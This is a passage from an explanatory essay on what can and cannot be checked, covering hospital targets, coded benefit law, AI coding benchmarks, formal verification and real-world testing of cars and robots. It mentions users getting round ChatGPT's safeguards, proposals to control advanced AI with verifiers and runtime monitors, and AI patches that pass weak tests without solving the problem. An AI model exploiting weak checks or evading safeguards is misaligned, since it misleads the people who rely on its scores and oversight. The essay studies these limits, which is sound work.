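| There is no complete list of possible solutions | None; proofs and programs have no such list either |
| Each problem is essentially unique | A score earned in one case may not apply to the next |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | A good score may hide trouble moved elsewhere |
| Rival explanations lead to different remedies | Each explanation suggests a different measure |
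| Planners are responsible for the harm they cause | Thousands of failed attempts are unacceptable |

Rival explanations of a social problem make it especially hard to choose a measure of success. A planner who blames street homelessness on a shortage of housing might count the homes built, while one who blames addiction might count the people in treatment. Each measure depends on a theory of the cause, so the same programme could do well on one and badly on the other.

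A social problem can have a definite test of success. The campaign against smallpox depended on the cooperation of governments, clinics and villages across the world, and it met its test when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Rittel and Webber's conclusion that policies responding to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false" therefore goes too far as a claim about every social problem. They also wrote that it makes no sense to talk about optimal solutions "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". Governments impose such qualifications whenever they choose one number and a deadline. The problem then has a score, but people may improve the score without improving what the government cares about.

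### Goodhart's law and the four-hour target

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the outcome they want. The economist Charles Goodhart studied Britain's use of money-supply targets to control inflation and concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, attribute the collapse to people changing their behaviour when they know that others will use their data to control them. For example, short hospital waits may be a good sign of a well-run department when managers aren't judged on them. If managers' jobs depend on the recorded wait, they have a reason to look for the easiest way to shorten it, which may not be to run the department better.

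In the early 2000s, England applied this kind of pressure to its accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The government required hospitals to deal with a rising share of A&E patients within four hours. It published star ratings for hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, and poor results put trust managers at greater risk of dismissal. The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were attending.

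Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of less welcome responses:

- Departures from A&E peaked at the four-hour mark.
- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which officials measured performance.
- Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances from reaching other emergencies.
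- A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

In 2004–05, hospitals recorded 96% of patients as spending less than four hours in A&E, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. Patients can misremember, and some hospitals were using recording systems more than ten years old, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure cheating. Bevan and Hood argue more broadly that when a target is met, officials can't tell which of four things happened. The whole service may have improved, the measured part may have improved at the expense of the rest, staff may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or someone may have manipulated the data.

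Other evidence is more favourable. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts in England and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the policy shortened affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. The King's Fund, a health think tank, links a spike in admissions just before four hours to the target being pass-or-fail, and suggests that staff could have avoided some of these admissions with more time.

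Bevan and Hood relied on inquiries, spot checks and surveys, and they acknowledge that nobody had systematically audited the figures. Their evidence shows that gaming happened, but not how much of the improvement was due to gaming. The mortality result is a strong reason to think the target did real good, even if some hospitals gamed it.

A pass-or-fail target can still encourage bad decisions. Suppose one bed is free and two patients need it, one who has waited 3 hours 50 minutes and another who has waited 11 hours. Giving the bed to the newer arrival avoids a breach of the four-hour target, while giving it to the other patient doesn't improve the figures, because that wait has already breached the target. NHS England considered using the average wait instead, so that time beyond the fourth hour would count. But an average treats every minute equally, so it would give the two patients the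 same priority even if the longer wait had become much more dangerous.

The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that people who wait 12 hours or more in A&E are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who wait two hours. The four-hour figure can change little even when such waits become far more common. According to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026), 72.5% of patients met the four-hour limit in January 2026, only 1.3 percentage points fewer than in December, while the number who waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a decision to admit them rose by 41%, to a record 71,517.

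The four-hour target didn't necessarily cause these long waits. Annual attendances have risen by 6.5 million since 2011–12, and the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) suggests that full wards may be limiting progress. It records that hospitals last met the national standard of 95% of patients within four hours in 2013–14. They managed 74.9% in 2025–26, and the current interim target is 85% by 2028–29.

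The headline figure also combines major departments with units that treat less serious injuries. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2026) reports that in March 2026, 77.1% of all A&E patients were dealt with within the limit, but only 64.1% of those at major departments were. A trust could therefore raise its figure by treating more minor injuries, without shortening waits in its major department. If it deals with 64% of 1,000 major cases and 98% of 600 minor cases in time, its overall figure is 77%. With 1,000 minor cases and the same success rates, it would be 81%.

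The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) recommends that any future rewards for four-hour performance should also depend on 12-hour waits, and that hospitals with waits of 24 hours or more should be ineligible. These conditions would make it harder for hospitals to earn rewards while neglecting the patients who have waited longest. But both conditions still concern waiting times, and the National Audit Office finds that there is too little national measurement of whether admitted patients get the right treatment at the right time.

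### Benefit rules written as code

Some social rules are precise enough for a computer to apply. Catala is a programming language for turning legislation, such as tax and benefit law, into working programs. *Catala* (2021) describes using it to code the entire calculation of French family benefits, which vary with the number of dependent children in a household. The code is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law, and powers an online calculator. The paper also reports a discrepancy between this code and the 365 lines of Python that cover the same benefits in OpenFisca, an existing program.

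A program like this can calculate a household's payment from the facts about that household. Like a tax bill, the payment follows from written rules, so a developer could generate as many practice cases as a model needs. This is possible because legislators had already settled the goals. People can disagree about whether wealthy families should receive as much as poor ones, but a 2015 reform reduced the payments to wealthier households, and the program applies that decision. It can't show whether the reform was fair or helped any children.

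Someone also has to establish the facts. French law pays family benefits to the person who has "effective and permanent" responsibility for the child. If two separated parents each claim that their daughter lives mainly with them, an official or a judge has to weigh the evidence and decide how those words apply to the family. The program takes that decision as an input, so coding the law hasn't removed the problem of open texture.

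### What software tests leave out

Programming also has a gap between what a machine can check and what people want. An August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without further work.

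Four of those 15 submissions had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original tasks took. Software can easily detect some of these faults, and many projects already use it to check formatting. It is much harder to write a test for whether documentation is clear or whether code will confuse the next person who edits it.

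METR's researchers had made those judgements themselves, so for a larger study in March 2026 METR recruited maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31. METR included the failed patches to check whether the tests had rejected good work, and found that they had on only one of 27 tasks.

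Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rate of AI patches by 0.68, and counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. Across the five models, the percentage of patches that passed the tests exceeded the percentage that maintainers accepted by an average of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

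They objected to style, but also to patches that passed the tests yet broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

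METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work, and METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the agents. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents.

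The 68% baseline also shows that human review is an imperfect standard, since maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the patches their own project had once accepted. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the disagreement seems to be largely about finishing touches. An automatic verifier that copied one maintainer exactly would still disagree with others.

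Tests can also check the wrong thing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

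The faults could make scores too low or too high. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, so a model could fail despite doing sensible work. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. Some instructions directed models towards the wrong behaviour. The two reviews differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent review chose in 4.1%.

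The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, perhaps because weak tests accepted incomplete work or because the model guessed requirements that nobody had stated. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the benchmark's origins in real projects, where developers discuss a change at length and then write tests for that particular change. Those tests were not meant to define success for every possible solution.

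### Checkability as a matter of degree

These cases suggest that whether a computer can check a piece of work depends on which question someone asks about it. Most work raises some questions that a machine can answer and others that people have to judge:

| Work | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether it follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
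| Software patch | Whether it passes the tests | Whether it is clear and worth maintaining |
| Family benefit | The payment, given the facts | Who is responsible for the child, and whether the rule is fair |
| A&E care | The length of each recorded stay | Whether the patient received the right treatment |

Wei's "verifier's law" treats verifiability as a matter of degree, but the important question is how much of the desired outcome a check covers. Checking a proof covers almost all of it once the formal statement is right. The time recorded for A&E care matters to patients, but it leaves out most of what makes treatment good.

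The gaps also affect what a model learns. The experiments with noisy verifiers suggest that random errors mainly slow training down, but a test suite that ignores readability gives clear and confusing code the same score every time, so training against it doesn't directly reward clear code. Models may still improve in ways that the tests don't measure. METR found that the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, although its comparison can't show whether this came from practice on checkable tasks or from training aimed at quality.

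## Why can a plan for the physical world not be proved correct like a theorem?

Lean can settle whether a proof is valid because the statement and the axioms contain everything the result depends on. But whether a plan to land an aircraft or treat a patient will work depends on things outside the plan, such as the wind, the state of the engines or the patient's body. Engineers can describe these things in equations and prove that the plan succeeds according to those equations, which is called formal verification. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the equations describe it accurately.

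### What the model has to supply

Consider an insulin pump that chooses doses for a person with diabetes. Before anyone can prove that a dose is safe, somebody has to supply:

- the laws: how insulin, food and exercise change blood glucose
- the present state: the glucose level now, and how much earlier insulin is still active
- the parameters: how strongly this patient responds to a unit of insulin
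- the limits of what can happen: the largest sensor error, or the hardest exercise the patient might take
- a formal goal: "the patient is unharmed" might become "glucose stays above 3.9 mmol/L for the next six hours"

Suppose the patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L and, according to the model, each unit of insulin lowers it by 2. Two units would bring it to 4, just above the lower limit, and a computer can instantly prove that this follows from the model. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 3, the same dose brings it to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof contains no mistake, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem, but a blood test would.

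The formal goal can also leave something out. If the goal is only to keep a patient's glucose above 3.9 mmol/L, a plan could meet it for years while the glucose stays high enough to damage the eyes.

### Proving that two aircraft will not collide

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows how much a proof about a physical system can achieve. When another aircraft comes too close, the system gives the pilot a vertical instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its goal is defined exactly: no other aircraft should come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

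Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the positions and speeds from which each instruction is safe. In simplified form, their theorem is:

(starting conditions and safe region) → [(instruction; pilot's response; flight)*] no near collision

The arrow means "implies", the square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the asterisk allows any number of repetitions. If the aircraft start in a safe region, and the system gives only instructions that are safe from the current position, no permitted response by the pilot leads to a near collision. A pilot may climb faster than instructed, so there are infinitely many permitted responses. The researchers verified the result for all of them with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

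A simple case shows where a safe region comes from. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, head-on, and closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The aircraft must gain 100 feet before the horizontal gap falls to 500 feet. The gentlest response the model permits is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft then takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 25 feet per second, gaining 39 feet, and about 2.4 seconds more to gain the other 61. The instruction is therefore safe only if the aircraft start at least roughly 5,000 feet apart, or roughly 9,000 feet if the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding.

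The full proof covers delayed responses and aircraft approaching from any direction, but it still depends on several assumptions:

- The aircraft's horizontal velocity relative to each other stays constant.
- The other aircraft keeps the same vertical speed.
- The pilot complies within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.
- The pilot's own vertical acceleration never exceeds a set limit.

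The assumption that pilots will follow the warning system can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after an older warning system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

Jeannin and colleagues also compared their safe regions with the table that ACAS X uses to choose instructions. They checked 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous instruction in about eight days on a cluster of computers. Even when they allowed for later corrective instructions, they found between 32 million and 899 million cases, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, in which the table's choice failed the safety condition and another choice met it. Not all of these cases are dangerous, because the condition is stricter than it needs to be.

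In one case, from a check that did not allow for later corrections, the system created the danger. The other aircraft was 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft was climbing at 33 feet per second. They were due to pass in 20 seconds. If both had carried on, the pilot's aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the other. The table's instruction was to stop climbing. A pilot who levelled off at a quarter of gravity would have gained only about 70 more feet, while the other aircraft would have descended to 100 feet above the pilot's original height. They would have passed about 30 feet apart vertically, unless the system changed its instruction in time. The developers of ACAS X had found the same fault independently through simulation and were correcting it.

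Jeannin and colleagues describe this comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. It covered only the states stored in the table, while the real system also interpolates between them. It also relied on exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, which real sensors can't provide.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions and reduced the labour. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) allows the other aircraft to manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. It still assumes a limit on that aircraft's acceleration, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human interaction, and introduces a method that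 derives an explicit safe region automatically.

### How fast errors grow

Aircraft encounters are relatively easy to model because they are short and errors grow slowly. If a sensor's reading of a steady vertical speed is off by 1 foot per second, the predicted height is off by 20 feet after 20 seconds. Measuring the speed ten times more accurately would allow a prediction ten times as long with the same final error.

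In other systems, including the weather, small errors multiply. Suppose an error starts at size e, doubles every T days, and makes the prediction useless when it reaches size E. Then

useful time = T × log₂(E ÷ e)

Making e ten times smaller adds T × log₂(10), or about 3.3T days, however good the measurement already was.

Suppose an error in forecast temperature doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless at 3.2 °C. A starting error of 0.1 °C allows five doublings, or ten days of useful forecasts. Reducing it to 0.01 °C extends this to about 17 days, and 0.001 °C to about 23. A useful forecast a year ahead would require a starting error below 10⁻⁵⁴ °C, which no instrument could achieve. Faster computers don't remove this limit, because the error is in the measurements the calculation starts from.

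Sensitive systems can still have predictable averages. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Frequent correction also reduces the need for long-range prediction. A thermostat can control a room's temperature without predicting next week's, because it keeps measuring and adjusting.

### The case for guarantees in the world

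*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using formal guarantees to control advanced AI systems. In this approach, a world model predicts how a situation changes after an action, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. They also suggest that a self-driving car that drives a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. That is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The result might also stop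 applying if other drivers behaved differently around such cars.

The authors' most encouraging precedent is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit a deeper theory of engineering with cutting the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, but engineers didn't need a perfect model of every bridge.

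A verifier can avoid exact prediction by using conservative bounds. Suppose doctors know only that a unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by between 1 and 3.5 mmol/L. If the patient's glucose starts at 8, one unit leaves it at 4.5 or higher, so the verifier can approve that dose without knowing the exact response. Two units could leave it at 1, so the verifier rejects that dose. But if the patient responds weakly, the approved dose might lower glucose only to 7, and the patient might need more. Guaranteeing safety can therefore make treatment less effective.

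The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Either way, the definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, even apart from disagreements about which risks are acceptable.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the available models of the world are too rough to support strong guarantees. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally verified software on the lander but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

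*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, accepts that the guarantees concern a model. It replies that a model can be incomplete and still sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

Dickson also objects that a proof needs detailed data about initial conditions. For a virus, he thinks a precise prediction would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of cells. The defenders reply that incomplete measurements are enough if only a bound is needed.

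Whether that reply works depends on how fast the bound widens. In the weather example, a starting uncertainty of 0.1 °C grows to about 102 °C after 20 days. A forecast of 10 °C, give or take 102 °C, may be sound, but it is useless. The same defence includes the concession that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific understanding that are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics".

For viruses, it suggests a test much simpler than simulating a body. Researchers would check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus couldn't infect a person. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

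This shortcut still requires a reliable negative result for every pair. A model that predicts most interactions correctly isn't enough, since a single missed route into a cell would make the guarantee false. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals to verify biological safety would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, but he supports the point by noting that the function of much human RNA remains unknown.

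Plans that depend on people are even harder to prove correct. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound bound on human psychology. The article, which defends the approach, concedes that it is less suitable where the outcome depends on particular individuals, and unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open for safety to be specified formally. Large numbers of people can be more predictable, as when an electricity company estimates demand across a city.

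The dispute is partly about how strong a guarantee the proposal promises. Dickson says its supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. Dickson's objection better fits an earlier paper he was also criticising, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which made stronger claims about proof.

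The defenders would also add a runtime monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a safer backup controller if they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next two time steps. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. This answers a critic in the discussion of the defence, who objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A more serious limitation is that the approach requires a safe fallback. A chemical plant may be able to shut down, but a surgeon can't restore an organ after removing it.

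### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. One reason he gave was that feedback loops in information technology are much faster.

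The programme's May 2026 plan, set out by Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier US programme had produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks, including attacks on a manned helicopter. The verification covered the helicopter's software, not the physics of its flight. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. The change of focus doesn't show that physical guarantees are impossible, but the programme has not yet supplied the demonstration that would answer Dickson.

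Ammann also expects people to focus more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests that verification may need to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A computer could then check that the parts of a climate model don't contradict one another, which is useful but doesn't establish that the climate will behave as the model predicts.

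### Which physical tasks suit proof?

The evidence favours formal guarantees where the laws are well known, the period is short or frequent correction is possible, and the dangerous states are easy to define. On that basis, physical tasks divide roughly as follows:

| Task | What a proof could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping two aircraft apart | Safety from stated positions | Pilots or aircraft may not behave as assumed |
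| Controlling a power grid | Stability under listed loads and faults | A fault may be missing from the list |
| Choosing an insulin dose | A cautious upper limit for the next few hours | The patient's response may move outside the assumed range |
| Forecasting a particular day's weather months ahead | Bounds too wide to use | Small errors multiply |
| Showing that a new drug is harmless | Limits on a few known mechanisms | Much of the relevant biology is unknown |
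| Predicting one person's reaction to a message | Almost nothing | No reliable laws or complete measurements |

For tasks in the upper rows, AI could practise much as it does in mathematics. One method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never increases as the system runs and so shows that the system remains stable. Such functions are much easier to check than to find, so AI could propose controllers, along with functions that certify them, and have them checked quickly for any number of starting conditions. But more proofs, like more invented patient records, would not make the underlying model of the world more accurate. The figures in the ACAS X model for how quickly and firmly pilots respond came from earlier research on the system, not from the theorem prover.

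## What does it cost to test a candidate solution in the world, and can that cost be cut?

When nobody can prove that a plan will work, somebody has to try it. For software this costs very little. A developer puts the patch into a fresh copy of the project, runs the tests for a few seconds or minutes, and throws the copy away. Trying out a medicine, a robot or a public policy can be expensive in seven ways:

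- Waiting: the result may take months or years to appear.
- Money: somebody has to pay for staff, materials and equipment.
- Noise: chance affects the result, so a single trial settles little.
- No reset: the trial changes the patient, the market or the machine, and nobody can change it back.
- Few parallel trials: the world has a limited number of robots, willing patients and countries.
- Harm: a failed attempt can injure people or ruin a business.
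- Unclear cause: many things happen between an action and its result, and any of them may be responsible.

Noise in the results adds to most of the other burdens of testing, because the usual response is to run more trials, and each trial takes time and money and may put someone at risk.

### Telling a small improvement from chance

Suppose a health service sends people a letter inviting them to a check-up, and 5.0% of them book one. A new letter would in fact raise this to 5.5%, but nobody knows that yet. To find out, the service can send each letter to a randomly chosen group. The standard formula for the size of each group is

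people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the letters were equally good, chance would produce a "significant" difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With these rates,

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 31,000

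so the service needs about 62,000 people to choose between two letters. Because the formula squares the difference, small improvements are disproportionately expensive. A new letter that reached only 5.25% would need about 122,000 people per group, while one that doubled the rate to 10% would need about 430.

During training, a model might write eight letters, which must then be compared to find which were better than average. Testing each letter on a separate group of 31,000 people would take about 250,000 people, whereas scoring eight code patches takes eight runs of the tests.

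Training can manage with less certainty than this, but this much noise would still slow it down enormously. If a letter passes when one recipient books an appointment, the better letter passes 5.5% of the time and the worse one 5.0%. The gap, which *Rate or Fate?* calls J, is only 0.005, compared with 0.7 for the poor filter in the earlier example. By the formula above, telling good from bad this way takes thousands of times as many observations as it does with the filter.

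Medicines cost more to test than letters. Thomas Moore and colleagues (*BMJ Open*, 2020) estimated that 225 trials supporting US drug approvals between 2015 and 2017 had a median cost of $48 million per trial and about $41,000 per patient. At that cost per patient, a trial with 62,000 patients would cost about $2.5 billion. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, calculated from data for 2011 to 2020 that only 7.9% of drugs entering human trials were approved, and that getting from those trials to approval took 10.5 years on average.

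Trials can be much cheaper and faster than this. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments ran inside ordinary hospitals. Staff entered patients through a short online form, and the main outcome was whether the patient had died within 28 days. The trial began in March 2020. In July its organisers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 22.9% of about 2,100 patients given dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had died, against 25.7% of about 4,300 patients on usual care. The simple design saved money and let many hospitals recruit at once, but the wait for results was short because deaths from COVID-19 usually occur within weeks. The same design could not show within a few months whether a treatment extends life by ten years.

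### Showing that something rarely happens

Some tests are expensive because the event they measure is rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car exactly as deadly as the benchmark would complete the distance without a death only 5% of the time. That gives

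n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. The approximation 3 ÷ r works for medicines too. To show with 95% confidence that a drug causes a particular injury in fewer than one patient in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 patients without a single case.

A car safer than the benchmark can still fail the test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If a single death occurs, reaching the same level of confidence requires about 435 million miles in total.

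Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers. If the cars were 20% less deadly, showing it with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% less deadly, it would take 215 billion miles. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving because they are more common. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars matched that rate.

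### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

RAND used its figures to argue that developers couldn't finish this testing before selling the cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has gathered much of its evidence while carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation.

Those miles included at least one death, though. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The rider died in hospital. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in only about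 three deaths, too few to compare with confidence. The national rate also covers motorways and rural roads, where Waymo has done little of its driving.

Crashes that injure people are more common than fatal ones and provide much better evidence. Waymo's cars had about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, after adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Using injuries to estimate the effect on deaths is reasonable only if the cars avoid both about equally well.

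The company calculated these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion using data from an earlier period. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that a driver would normally report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

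Even counting the crashes was laborious. Driverless car companies must report bumps that an ordinary driver would ignore. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as the automation being switched off. They then judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads met that standard.

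Causes are harder still to establish. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, a period in which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. In one, an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nobody can rerun that crash with a human driver in the Waymo's place to see whether the driver would have prevented it. A coding agent's developer, by contrast, could restore a task's starting state and run it again with a different agent.

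Testing through a paid service saves money and time, because passengers help pay for the miles and a growing fleet collects them in parallel. But it exposes the public to any remaining mistakes, and the evidence goes out of date as the company changes its software. The 271 million miles combine the records of many versions. Kalra and Paddock foresaw this problem, noting that it would take many millions of miles to verify each change in performance statistically.

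### Trials on real robots

Testing robots is slow compared with testing software, even though an attempt at a household task may take about a minute and failures are usually minor, such as a dropped cup. The newsletter Understanding Robots explained why in October 2026. A person usually has to put the objects and the robot back in place after every attempt, and robots overheat and break down. A language model can answer a benchmark's 250 questions in parallel, but running 250 robot tasks takes either many robots or a lot of time. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 attempts on six robots when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

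Some of the time spent on real-world testing is due to poor organisation, which engineers can fix. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test bench that fixes the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights. Before each attempt, a transparent image of the correct layout appears over the live camera picture, so the operator can quickly put every object back in the right place. Running 18 tasks ten times each on this bench took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per attempt, including the reset. That total excludes the time three people then spent scoring the recordings, without knowing which model had controlled the robot.

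π0.5, which the US company Physical Intelligence released openly in 2025, did best of the ten models tested. It completed 23 of its 180 attempts (12.8%), and the runner-up completed 13 of 180 (7.2%). Human experts controlling the same robots completed all of theirs. The gap between the two models could easily be luck. If the attempts are treated as independent, it falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold. By the sample-size formula, detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 450 attempts per model, two and a half times as many as the benchmark includes.

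Results for a single task are even less precise. A robot that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, by the same rule that gave 275 million miles for cars. A robot with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

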